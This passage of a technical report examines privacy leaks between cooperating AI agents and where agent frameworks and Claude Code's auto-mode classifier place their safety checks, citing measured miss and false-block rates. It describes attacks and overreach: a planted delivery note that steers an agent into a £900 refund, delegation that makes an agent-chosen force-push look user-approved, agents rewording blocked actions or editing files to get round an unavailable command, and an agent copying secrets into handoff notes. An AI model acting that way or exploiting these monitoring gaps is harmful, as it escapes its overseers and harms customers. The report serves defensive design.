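El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish three levels of seriousness. The first is sharing more than the task requires, which breaks a policy of data minimisation, the principle that each part of a system should receive only the personal data it needs. The second is the risk of later harm that such sharing creates, because a compromised agent could steal the extra data or a log could preserve it. The third is an actual breach, in which the data reaches somebody who should not have it. The researchers say they measure the first level and the conditions for the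 second. They do not claim that every internal leak is a breach, although the abstract's phrase about missed "violations" is easy to read as a claim about breaches. They add that a company with fully trusted agents and secure logs may reasonably accept some over-sharing.

Their legal argument is fairly strong in Europe. Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679*) requires organisations to process by default only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. This duty covers how much data they collect, how far they process it and who can access it. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, applies the principle to individual steps. In its example of a system that answers emails, the step that checks a reply's grammar doesn't need the recipient's name, and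 the step that sends the reply doesn't need to analyse the text. By that standard, a subagent that books appointments should not receive a diagnosis. Britain's regulator, the ICO, also lists agents that process more personal information than necessary as a new risk, but presents this as an early view.

American health law is looser than the benchmark. Its "minimum necessary" rule also covers use within an organisation, but *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, from the US health department (HHS), explains that organisations can set access by role. A hospital may give doctors and nurses the entire medical record where their work requires it, as long as it justifies this in writing, and it need not review each use. The rule also exempts disclosures between healthcare providers for treatment. If a hospital could set an agent's access in the same way, some of the messages that AgentLeak counts as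 leaks would be lawful. El Yagoubi and colleagues accept that the legal status of messages between agents is unsettled and that their paper is not legal guidance.

The two sides also tend to overlook people who share a system. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) studies organisations where many employees use the same agents, so one person's data can reach another through messages or shared memory. A colleague who reads someone's medical details this way is an unauthorised reader, even though the data never leaves the company. A benchmark could score such leaks separately from leaks outside the company. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) did something similar in a joint test of 12 realistic tasks, which treated sharing too much data, sharing it with the wrong audience and crossing access boundaries as different types of risk.

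For a reader who cares only about disclosure to outsiders, the 27.2% for final answers is more relevant than the 68.8% for messages. Even that may overstate the problem, because the person who reads the answer may be an employee with a right to the whole record. Tool calls also matter to such a reader, because they can send data to other companies. In AgentLeak's smaller sample, agents put private fields that the task did not need into tool calls in 62 to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model. Final answers in that sample almost never leaked private data, unlike those in the main test, so the two sets of rates are not directly comparable. A check on the final answer cannot detect data already sent to an outside service, but a check on the tool call can detect it and stop the call.

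Private data in messages between agents can reach outsiders when another company runs the receiving agent, when contractors can read the logs, or when an attacker controls one of the agents. A builder has much less reason to check messages for privacy if all the agents run in one program, with short-lived logs and a single user, at least outside regulated fields.

### Defences and their cost in completed tasks

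El Yagoubi and colleagues first tried existing defences on a separate set of scenarios without attackers. They list eight configurations, including one with no defence, and give leak rates for six:

| Defence | Final answer | Messages and memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 31% |
| Privacy instructions in the prompt | 19% | 29% |
| Separate roles for agents | 22% | 28% |
| Filter on the final output | 1% | 31% |
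| Llama Guard | 6% | 30% |
| Prompt Guard | 8% | 29% |

The output filter almost eliminated leaks in answers but had no effect on leaks in the messages between agents, which it never received. The prompt instructions are a more informative test because they could have affected the messages too. They cut leaks in answers by more than half but barely changed leaks in messages. The models apparently followed the instructions when answering the user but not when writing to each other.

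Other entries in the table are harder to explain. Prompt Guard, Meta's detector for prompt injection, should have had nothing to detect in runs without an attacker, yet leaks in answers fell from 48% to 8% with Prompt Guard in place. With no defence, answers also leaked more often than messages and memory, the reverse of the main result. AgentLeak says these tasks were chosen because they involve more disclosure. That could explain the high rate in answers, but not why the internal rate was less than half of the 68.8% measured for messages in the main test.

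AgentLeak also tested a check on the internal channels, an interceptor that masked any private field the task did not allow before it entered a message or the shared memory. In 120 scenarios on the frameworks CrewAI and LangChain, internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. The share of completed tasks also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some subagents had a legitimate need for the data that the interceptor removed. The agents therefore lost about one in every 17 tasks they would otherwise have completed, though with so few scenarios the true loss could be considerably smaller or larger. Stricter settings reduced completion much more. When agents could share no sensitive data at all, they completed only 35 to 65% of tasks in a separate set of 50 scenarios.

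The interceptor had no visible effect on final answers, which leaked private data in 8.2% of scenarios without it and 8.1% with it. This is probably because the orchestrator already held the data and could put it in the answer without receiving it from a subagent. In this test, cleaning the messages was no substitute for an exit check, and someone concerned only with what the user reads would have had fewer tasks completed with no visible reduction in leaks.

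The 2.4% is also close to a best case. The interceptor used the scenario's own list of allowed fields, which the benchmark also uses to decide what counts as a leak. A company has no such list until somebody writes one for each agent and each kind of message. The list is easy to write for the refund agent, since an order number and an amount are usually enough, and ordinary software can enforce a message format with only those two fields. Adding a free-text field for notes would make leaks possible again. In a programming case from *ToolPrivacyBench*, an agent fixed a security problem and then copied the secrets involved into the documentation and the handoff notes.

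## Where the main orchestration frameworks run their checks

Builders of agent chains usually use an orchestration framework, a library or hosted service that runs each agent's loop, carries out its tool calls and moves tasks between agents. The framework determines where a developer can put a check, such as one that limits a shop's order agent to reporting an order number and a delivery status. It sometimes also determines whether an attached check runs at all.

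### The rules in OpenAI's Agents SDK

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for Python and JavaScript, has three kinds of guardrail. An input guardrail checks the text given to its agent, and an output guardrail checks the agent's answer. A tool guardrail can check both a proposed call to its tool and the result. Each guardrail is a function that the developer writes, often one that uses a small, cheap model to do the check. If the check fails, the guardrail can stop the run. A tool guardrail can also reject a single call, or replace a single result, and let the run continue.

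According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails run only for the first agent in the chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer. Tool guardrails run on the function tools they are attached to, whichever agent makes the call.

Suppose the shop attaches input and output guardrails to all three of its agents, and tool guardrails to the order lookup and the payment tool. The orchestrator has no function tools, only ways of passing work on. The developer builds two versions of the chain. In the transfer version, the orchestrator passes the conversation to the order agent. The order agent passes it to the refund agent, which pays the refund and replies to the customer. In the delegation version, the orchestrator calls the other two agents as tools and writes the reply itself.

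| Guardrail | Transfer | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator, input | Runs | Runs |
| Orchestrator, output | Does not run | Runs |
| Order agent, input and output | Neither runs | Both run only if the delegated call counts as a separate run |
| Order lookup, tool | Runs before and after the call | Runs before and after the call |
| Refund agent, input | Does not run | Runs only if the delegated call counts as a separate run |
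| Refund agent, output | Runs | Runs only if the delegated call counts as a separate run |
| Payment tool, tool | Runs before and after the call | Runs before and after the call |

In the transfer version, the order agent opens the courier's planted note, and neither of its own guardrails runs. Only the guardrail on the order lookup could catch the note. The final answer comes from the refund agent, so a privacy check attached only to the orchestrator's output would never run either. Developers who use transfers therefore have to put an output guardrail on every agent that might give the final answer.

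The delegation column depends on whether the toolkit treats a call to a delegated agent, which OpenAI describes as nested inside a tool call, as a separate run. If it does, the order agent is both the first and the last agent in that run, so its guardrails would check the task it receives and the report it sends back. This is probably how it works, since a delegated agent produces a finished output, but OpenAI's guardrail documentation doesn't say so. If the call isn't a separate run, the guardrails cover six of the ten steps in the kettle example and miss all four messages between agents. A developer can check this quickly by giving the order agent an input guardrail that always trips and seeing whether a delegated task still gets through.

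### Guardrails that trip too late

By default, an input guardrail starts at the same time as the agent it protects. OpenAI's *Guardrails* page for the JavaScript version explains that this keeps the delay short, but that the agent may already have used tools by the time the guardrail trips. For example, a customer might demand $1,000 from a single support agent that has its own payment tool. A small model judges the demand while the agent's model reads it and calls the payment tool, so the guardrail might stop the run only after the money has left. In the shop's three-agent chain, several model calls come before the payment, so the guardrail will usually finish first, but a slow one could still be too late.

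Developers can switch an input guardrail to blocking mode, in which the agent starts only after the request has passed. OpenAI recommends this mode when starting the agent would be too expensive or too risky. Its JavaScript samples turn blocking mode on, but its Python sample keeps the default, which runs the guardrail alongside the agent. One JavaScript sample also has its condition reversed, so a guardrail meant to stop homework questions would let them through and stop everything else. Even copied guardrails therefore need to be tested on both harmful and harmless requests.

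### Tools and handoffs that tool guardrails miss

Tool guardrails work only on function tools, which the developer writes as ordinary functions. The exceptions listed in the Python version of *Guardrails* include tools that OpenAI hosts, such as web search, file search and the code interpreter, and the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and editing files. They also include hosted connections to MCP servers (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for linking models to outside tools).

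Hosted web search and the built-in shell are among the tools where a check matters most, because web search brings in strangers' text and a shell can do almost anything on the machine. If somebody rebuilt the attack by Triedman and colleagues with these two tools, tool guardrails would inspect neither the hostile page nor the command it led to.

Tool guardrails don't apply to handoffs either, because handoffs go through a separate part of the toolkit. The built-in method for turning an agent into a tool also has no setting for tool guardrails, but a developer can get around this by writing an ordinary function that runs the subagent and making that function the tool. The tool's guardrails then receive the task before the subagent runs and the report after it finishes, so they work as message checks.

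Human approval covers more, including calls made after a transfer or inside a delegated agent. A developer can mark a tool as needing approval, and the run then pauses before each call to it until a person or a policy accepts or rejects the call. OpenAI suggests approvals for shell commands and sensitive MCP actions. The application can store a paused run and resume it later, so the reviewer doesn't have to be available when the run pauses. But each approval takes somebody's time, so builders can't require one for every call.

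### OpenAI's reason for the design

OpenAI runs input guardrails only on the user's request and output guardrails only on the final answer, because that is what it intended them for. According to the Python page, developers attach these guardrails to an agent rather than to the whole run because different agents need different guardrails, and keeping an agent and its guardrails together makes the code easier to read.

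This explains where the setting is, but it is a poor reason for skipping the guardrail when the agent comes later in the chain. If the refund agent needs its own check, that check should run when the refund agent does. The arrangement can also mislead anyone reading the refund agent's code. They will reasonably assume that its input guardrail checks what the agent receives, but the guardrail never runs when another agent transfers a task to it.

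OpenAI's advice suits chains better than its default does. For workflows with a manager and specialists, OpenAI tells developers not to rely only on the guardrails attached to agents, and to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect. In the shop, the refund limit check would go on the payment tool. It would run however the refund agent got its task, and also if the shop later added a fourth agent that used the same tool.

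### Ready-made checks and hooks in five frameworks

A ready-made check comes with its test already written, so the developer only has to switch it on and configure it. A hook is a point where the framework runs a test written by the developer, and it does nothing until the developer supplies one. The guardrails in the Agents SDK are all hooks, and only the approval step is ready-made. OpenAI also publishes a separate library of ready-made checks, including a prompt injection detector that runs before and after each tool call.

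Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) is mostly a set of hooks, called callbacks, around every agent, model call and tool call. Google's *Plugins* also lists some ready-made additions, including one that connects to Model Armor, Google's text-screening service. LangChain is an open-source framework whose agents run on LangGraph, a lower-level library from the same company. LangChain's *Guardrails* describes its checks as middleware, code that runs between the steps of an agent's loop. CrewAI divides work into tasks and assigns each one to an agent, and CrewAI's *Tasks* explains how a guardrail can inspect a task's output. Microsoft Foundry is a hosted service whose checks are classifiers that Microsoft has already trained.

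| Place | OpenAI Agents SDK | Google ADK | LangChain | CrewAI | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version or date of documentation | November 2026; Python details April 2026 | November 2026 | November 2026 | Version 1.15.11 | June 2026; preview status October 2026 |
| Entry | Hook | Ready-made | Ready-made for personal data | Hook | Ready-made |
| Tool call | Ready-made human approval; hook for other tests | Ready-made signature test; hook for content | Ready-made human approval; hook for other tests | Hook | Ready-made, in preview |
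| Tool result | Hook | Hook | Ready-made for personal data, off by default | Hook | Ready-made, in preview |
| Message | None for transfers; unclear for delegations | Hook | Hook; personal-data check if added to the subagent | Hook for the task; ready-made judge for the result | No separate point |
| Exit | Hook | Ready-made | Ready-made for personal data, off by default | Ready-made judge on the last task | Ready-made |
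| Whole run | None | Hook | Hook, for one agent's messages | Hook, for one task's messages | None |

Ready-made checks have very different purposes. Model Armor and Foundry's classifiers look for harmful content, while LangChain's built-in check looks for personal data in the form of email addresses, card numbers, web addresses and two kinds of network address. A customer's home address or purchase history would pass unless the developer wrote a detector for it. In AgentLeak, matching formats alone also missed most of the leaks.

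By default, LangChain also checks for personal data only at the entry, in the user's messages, and not in the model's answers or tool results. It would hide an email address that a customer typed, but not one that came back with her order record. If the check is switched on for answers and the system streams its reply in pieces, a card number can be split between two of them, so LangChain holds back the last 128 characters until more text arrives. If a custom detector looks for something longer than that, the beginning can reach the reader before the check has recognised it.

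#### Tool calls and tool results

Foundry is the only one of the five with ready-made classifiers at both tool points. The tool-response point, where Microsoft scans documents, emails and web pages for hidden instructions, is the right place to check the courier's note. But *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production*, a Microsoft post from October 2026, listed both classifiers as previews, which come without a service guarantee and which Microsoft does not recommend for production. A company that avoids previews can therefore use Foundry's own checks only at the entry and the exit.

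The ADK has a ready-made plugin that signs each tool call stored in a session and runs the tool only if the signature is valid. This protects against somebody who changes the stored call, but not against the refund agent's own request for £900.

At this point in the chain, a hook may serve the shop better than a ready-made check. No framework maker can supply the rule that a refund may not exceed the price of the order, because only the shop knows its prices and its policy. According to Google's *Safety and Security for AI Agents*, the developer can put such a rule in a callback that runs before the tool or build it into the tool itself. A tool in the ADK receives the model's arguments and, separately, a context that the developer can fill with fixed information. In Google's example, the context of a database tool lists the tables it may read, and the tool rejects a query about any other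 table, whatever the model's arguments are.

The payment tool could receive the order's price and the customer's original card in the same way, and compare them with the amount and account in the call. Google warns that a callback may not be enough when the call's arguments lack information the callback needs. The payment call in step 7 includes an amount and an account but not the kettle's price, so a callback would have to find the price elsewhere.

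#### Messages between agents

CrewAI is the only one of the five frameworks that puts its main guardrail on work passing from one agent to the next. A task guardrail checks an agent's output before the next task receives it. The developer can write the guardrail as a function, or describe the requirement in a sentence and have a model judge the output. CrewAI also has a setting that adds human review of the agent's answer. The last task's output is the output of the whole system, so a guardrail on that task works as an exit check.

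A function used this way has an advantage over the message check at step 5 of the kettle example, because CrewAI's record of a finished task includes the messages from the task's execution as well as the agent's output. If the guardrail receives the complete record, it can compare the order agent's report with the delivery note it was based on and detect that the £900 came from a field that courier staff can edit.

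CrewAI's own examples of guardrails concern quality more than attacks. They limit the length of a blog post, reject swear words and require a professional tone. Two of the design choices look weaker against an attacker. A guardrail written as a sentence uses the same model as the agent, so wording that misled the agent may mislead the guardrail too. And when a guardrail rejects an output, CrewAI sends the reason back to the agent and lets it try again, up to three times by default. This helps when a blog post is too long, but it also gives an agent that has taken on a planted instruction up to three more chances to produce a version that passes, each with an explanation of why the last one failed. For security checks, a developer may prefer to set the number of retries to zero.

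CrewAI sells a ready-made guardrail that tests whether an output is faithful to a reference text. Whether it would help the shop depends on the reference. If the reference were the order record, the guardrail would pass the report of a £900 refund, because the report matches that record.

Google's ADK offers more general hooks, with callbacks before and after every type of agent, so a developer can inspect both sides of a handoff but has to write the inspection. In LangChain, when one agent calls another, the developer normally passes the task as the subagent's user message, so the personal-data check would screen the task if the developer added the check to the subagent. Foundry's user-input point might work similarly, because Microsoft defines it as the prompt sent to a model or agent, but the company does not present it as a check on messages from other agents. Among finished products,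 Anthropic's Claude Code checks both the delegated task and the returned result.

A subagent's input is the orchestrator's output, so any framework that runs entry and exit checks on each subagent also checks the messages between them, whatever the feature is called. Those checks may still work poorly on messages. In Paul and Nandy's experiment, a content filter that worked well on poisoned documents had no effect on attacks carried by messages.

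#### The whole run

None of the five has a ready-made check that judges all the steps of several agents together. Foundry comes closest with Task Adherence, a preview control that looks for tool calls that don't match what the user asked. The ADK has a hook for the end of a run, but Google allows it only for cleanup and reporting, so it cannot change the answer. To stop something, a developer has to judge the history earlier, for example in the callback before each tool call, which can read the agent's stored state. OpenAI's three kinds of guardrail each check a single input, output or tool call rather than the run's full history.

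### Checks for one agent or for all of them

Frameworks also differ in how many agents a single check covers. In the ADK, a callback can belong to one agent, but a plugin applies to every agent, tool and model call that the same runner manages. Google recommends plugins for security rules, partly because developers then can't forget to add a rule to one of the agents. In LangChain, each agent has its own list of middleware, so if the shop adds a fourth agent, a developer has to remember to add the check to it.

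A global plugin in the ADK can also cause a local check to be skipped. Plugins run before an agent's own callbacks, and if a plugin returns a value, the framework skips the agent's callback for that step. A plugin that returns a stored answer to save money could therefore prevent a safety callback from running. A plugin can also prevent those after it in the list from running.

Foundry has a similar trap. An agent without its own guardrail inherits its model's, but a guardrail assigned to the agent replaces the model's completely. If the shop creates an agent guardrail that only checks tool results, the order agent gains a check at step 4 but loses whatever protection against hostile user requests its model's guardrail provided. Foundry's guardrails also cover only agents built in its own Agent Service, and Microsoft lists two controls that have no effect on agents even if a developer adds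 them. One is spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model is less likely to treat it as instructions.

Checks around each model call also give broad coverage. Everything an agent reads, whether a request, a tool result or a message, has to be in the model's input before it can influence the agent, so a check just before the call can examine it. NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* uses LangChain's hooks to run checks before and after every model call, including the intermediate steps where the model chooses tools. Google lists a third-party plugin for the ADK, Agent Threat Rules, that inspects the full prompt before each model call, along with the user's message and every tool call.

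The plugin uses fixed patterns instead of a model, so it is fast and predictable, but it would probably miss the order agent's matter-of-fact report. Repeated checking with model-based filters also takes extra compute, because the prompt grows with each step and the filter has to process much of the same text again.

### Agents visible only from outside

All these hooks work only if the developer controls the software running the agent. The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol is an open standard that lets agents built by different companies send each other tasks. Suppose the courier company runs its own agent, and the shop's orchestrator sends it a request over A2A for the kettle's location. Steps 3 and 4 then take place on the courier's machines. The shop never receives the delivery record, the planted note or the tool call that fetched them, and switching frameworks wouldn't change that. On this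 connection, the shop can check only the task it sends and the report it gets back.

The shop should treat that report as outside data, like a web page, even though it arrives as a message from another agent. Checking outgoing messages matters more here than it does inside the company. If the orchestrator sends the customer's purchase history along with the delivery address, the courier gets data it doesn't need, and the shop cannot take it back.

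Coverage of A2A traffic varies even within one vendor's products, so a company could switch on Google's Model Armor and still have none of its A2A messages screened. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Agent Gateway* explains that Model Armor can screen agents' outgoing A2A traffic if it goes through Google's Agent Gateway. For incoming traffic, this works only if the receiving agent was built with the ADK. In Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies, Model Armor screens the assistant itself, agents that employees make in the app and agents made by Google. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise* states that it does not screen interactions with an organisation's custom agents, including those reached over A2A.

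Even a screened report might contain the false claim about the refund. But the shop still runs its own refund agent, and a rule on the payment tool works the same whether the claim came from the shop's order agent or another company's.

### Whether entry and exit checks are good defaults

The main reasons to check only the beginning and the end are to save money, block fewer legitimate runs and reduce delay. An entry check runs once and can stop a bad request before an expensive model starts. With the 2% false positive rate assumed earlier, two checks would block about 4% of legitimate runs, compared with 18% for ten checks. Microsoft estimates that each intervention point in Foundry adds 50 to 100 milliseconds, so ten in a row would add between half a second and a second.

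OpenAI also points out that different agents can need different guardrails. Its standard example is a guardrail that stops customers from using a support agent to do their maths homework. This makes sense on the first agent in a chain, but on a refund agent it might mistake a request to add up three prices for homework and block a legitimate refund.

These are good arguments against putting the same model-based filter everywhere, but they barely apply to one specific rule in the right place. Comparing a refund with the price of an order needs no model call and takes almost no time. If the policy is correct, the rule also produces few false positives. LangChain describes fixed rules as fast, cheap and predictable but liable to miss subtle problems, and models as better at catching those but slower and more expensive. Even a full second of delay is small in a chain where three agents each wait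 for a model several times.

The lack of checks between entry and exit is serious. A shop with only entry and exit checks pays the £900, and most of the attacks described earlier also entered through data or messages. AWS makes the same criticism of checks on a model's input and output when describing its own agent toolkit. By the time an agent calls a tool, the model has decided what to send, and nothing has verified that the content is safe to act on.

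Entry and exit checks are therefore a reasonable default for a chatbot that only answers questions, but they are inadequate for a chain that can move money. Better defaults could only partly fix this, because the most useful rule depends on the shop's own policy. But a framework could warn a developer when an attached guardrail will never run, or when a tool that makes payments has no check.

In the meantime, the developer has to add the missing rule. The Agents SDK, the ADK, LangChain and CrewAI all have a hook that can run it before the tool call, though in the Agents SDK the guardrail runs only if the payment is a function tool. On Foundry, the developer can write the rule into the payment tool itself, which works in any framework and doesn't depend on a preview feature. An agent that also has a shell might reach the payment system by another route, so some builders add checks in a network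 gateway or in the operating system.

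## Claude Code: checks when a task is delegated and when the result returns

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run shell commands, edit files on the user's machine and start subagents. Its original safeguard was to ask the user to approve each command or file change, but people stopped paying attention to the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that users approved 93% of them. Users could also turn the requests off, which left them with no protection.

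Auto mode gives these decisions to a second model, the classifier. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode was the default for most individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). By November, new terminal sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Auto mode checks handoffs by default, both when a task is delegated and when the result returns, while the main frameworks mostly leave handoffs to the developer.

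### Four places for a check

| Place | What the check examines | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Tool result | Files, web pages and command output, before the agent reads them | Add a warning |
| Tool call | The proposed action | Block it |
| Delegation | The task, before the subagent starts | Deny it |
| Return | The subagent's actions and, in the November documentation, its final report | Add a warning |

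A separate detector scans tool results for hidden instructions. The classifier must approve shell commands, web requests and new subagents, but not reading files or editing most files inside the project folder. Auto mode suspends any standing permission to start subagents, so a user's earlier setting cannot turn off the delegation check.

When the classifier checks a tool call, it receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the tool results. Anthropic removes the prose because an agent could argue its way past the check, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved an action. It removes the tool results because hostile text enters through them. If the agent follows an instruction in a file to send passwords to some web address, the classifier doesn't receive the file's text, but it does receive the tool call that would send passwords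 to an address the user never mentioned.

Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. When the prose and the tool results were added, it got worse at detecting actions that went beyond the request. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The chosen combination also has a drawback, which is that the classifier cannot determine where a detail came from. For example, if the agent cancels a job called abc123, it may have found that name in a database or made it up.

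### Why a delegated task looks authorised

The classifier's hardest task is deciding whether the user authorised an action. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history. The user can authorise one by asking to force-push a particular branch, because that request names the exact action. Such an explicit request overrides most of the classifier's blocks.

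When an orchestrator delegates an action it chose, the action can look like one the user requested. Suppose the user asks for a clean-up, and the orchestrator decides that this requires a force-push and starts a subagent to do it. The orchestrator's instruction appears in the subagent where the user's message would normally be, so the classifier watching the subagent finds an explicit order to force-push and allows it, although no person gave that order. Anthropic therefore put a check at delegation, when the classifier still has the user's own words and the task still appears as something an agent chose.

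A vaguely worded task is less of a problem. If the orchestrator only tells the subagent to tidy up, the delegation check will probably let the task through. But if the subagent then tries to force-push, its own classifier will treat that as the subagent's decision and should block it. The delegation check is therefore most useful for tasks that spell out a dangerous action.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also concludes, independently, that output from an earlier agent does not prove authorisation, so each agent should confirm authorisation again before every privileged action, especially after a handoff. *Bounded Agents* (2026) adds that authority should shrink as it passes from the user to the orchestrator, the subagent and the tool. Established standards for delegated access can record who acted for whom but do not narrow the permissions at each step. Auto mode doesn't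 narrow them either, because it applies the same block and allow rules to a subagent as to the orchestrator.

A builder could also give the subagent's classifier the user's original messages, so it could compare each of the subagent's actions with what the user asked for. Anthropic does not discuss this option in its post. Including the messages would make the classifier's input longer, but it would help when a task looks reasonable at delegation and the subagent then chooses a harmful way to do it.

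In the shop, a delegation check that can read the customer's words would detect at step 6 that she never mentioned £900 or an account ending in 7719. But an honest refund also involves details she never typed, because the £40 price and her card number come from the shop's records. A check that cannot read those records would have trouble telling the two cases apart.

Agents can also message each other at times other than delegation and return. Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026) announced messages between separate Claude Code sessions, and a release from the same batch made the classifier review each outgoing message before delivery. The default rules allow messages between agents working together in the same session, so the classifier is probably lenient with those.

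### Why the return check only warns

A subagent may start with a harmless task and then be hijacked by a web page it reads. Before the orchestrator reads the subagent's report, the classifier therefore does a whole-run check on that subagent, reviewing everything it did. Most of the consequential actions have already passed a tool-call check, so this review is useful mainly when the actions look worse together than they did individually.

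Anthropic's March post describes a review of the subagent's actions only. That review would miss the £900 demand, because the shop's order agent only reads a record and puts the demand in its report. According to Anthropic's November documentation, the review now also covers the final report, where the demand appears. But the classifier then reads text an attacker may have influenced, which the design avoids when the classifier judges tool calls.

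If the classifier flags something, the orchestrator still receives the report, with a security warning in front of it. Anthropic doesn't explain why it chose a warning over a block, but there are good reasons to. The subagent has already acted, so withholding its report would undo nothing and could hide information that the orchestrator needs to repair the damage. Wrongly discarding a report could also waste an hour of work, whereas wrongly blocking one tool call only forces a retry.

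The warning still leaves the decision to a model that has just read the suspicious text. In some of Triedman and colleagues' CrewAI runs, such warnings made no difference. In auto mode, a classifier that does not read the report also checks the orchestrator's next shell command or web request. But it does not check edits inside the project or the answer to the user. If a subagent falsely reports that a software library is safe, the orchestrator can repeat the claim to the user.

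A builder with more at stake could treat flagged reports differently depending on which agent receives them. A warning may be enough when the next agent only writes a summary. In the shop, a flagged report should go to a staff member before the refund agent can act on it.

The two kinds of check also behave differently when the classifier fails. Claude Code blocks a tool call if the classifier gives no verdict on it. If the classifier is unavailable when a subagent finishes, the orchestrator still gets the report, with a note to verify the work first.

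### Misses and false positives in March 2026

Neither of Anthropic's two posts reports separate measurements of the handoff checks, and the November documentation gives no error rates for them. The published figures describe the classifier's decisions on actions, or auto mode as a whole, so they are only indirect evidence about these checks.

The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it considers the same input again and reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages itself, on three sets of actions:

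| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first has flagged, so it removes false positives but adds misses. Anthropic accepted the added misses because a check that blocked one harmless call in twelve would be very disruptive.

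The 17% miss rate is the most worrying figure and the least certain. It means about nine of 52 actions were missed, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30%. The 52 cases also come from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they exclude overreach nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission for a force-push. The delegation check may fail in the same way, because it also depends on judging whether the user's words cover the task.

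Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that judgement in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target or the acceptable risk was not, and examined 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorisation. They note that this does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous cases.

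Part of the problem was the position of the check, because 93 of the 253 actions were file edits inside the project, which never reached the classifier. When the usual clean-up command was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing the underlying files. The main problem was the classifier's accuracy. Among the 160 actions it reviewed, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Delegated tasks are often ambiguous in this way, so these results may be a better guide to the delegation check than the figures from ordinary use.

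### The cost of many checks in one run

False positives add up over the calls in a run just as they do along a chain. At an independent 0.4% per harmless call, the share of harmless 50-call runs with at least one false block is:

1 − 0.996⁵⁰ ≈ 18%

With the first stage alone, nearly every run would meet one:

1 − 0.915⁵⁰ ≈ 99%

Longer runs fare worse. At 200 checked calls, even the two-stage check would wrongly interrupt about 55% of harmless runs at least once.

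If each block ended the run, almost one in five harmless 50-call runs would fail. Auto mode instead tells the agent that the call was denied and instructs it to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. According to Anthropic, the agent usually finds one, so a false positive leads to a single retry. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial. That is an upper limit on the share of sessions affected by false blocks, since some of the denials were presumably justified.

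Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If the classifier has no information that a storage server belongs to the company, it may block every upload to it. Such errors affect fewer runs than the calculation suggests, but they affect those runs repeatedly. Auto mode therefore pauses after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, and goes back to asking the user. If errors were independent, the classifier would block three particular harmless calls in a row about once in 16 million times. Three blocks in a row almost always mean that the classifier lacks some information or that the agent keeps attempting something it shouldn't.

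Letting the agent continue also gives a compromised agent more attempts, as CrewAI's retries do. If each reworded attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three would succeed 43% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because a classifier that detects a force-push once tends to detect it again. Most denials also name only the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", without a written explanation, which gives the agent little help with rewording.

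In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run once it reached the limit on blocked actions. According to Anthropic's November documentation, it still prevents each blocked action but no longer ends the run. This lets a long overnight job continue when a misinformed classifier blocks actions by mistake, but it also lets a compromised agent keep trying. A builder who runs agents unattended could restore a limit in the software that starts them.

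### Human approval compared with the classifier

Anthropic's August post compares the classifier with the people it replaced. A research vendor hired by Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, swapped one permission request for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

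The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

The testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so people protecting their own company's database might do better. But Anthropic's data from real use also suggests that approval becomes a habit. Users accepted 97% of requests to run single actions but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work. People seem to pay more attention when they get fewer requests, each about a larger decision. A shop would therefore benefit more from having its staff approve large refunds than every database lookup.

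Some users already divide the work this way. Vorwerck describes Chad Kunsman, a Gusto engineer who goes back to checking each call by hand when he works on production systems. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic also recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the controlled study because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

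### Attacks by outside testers

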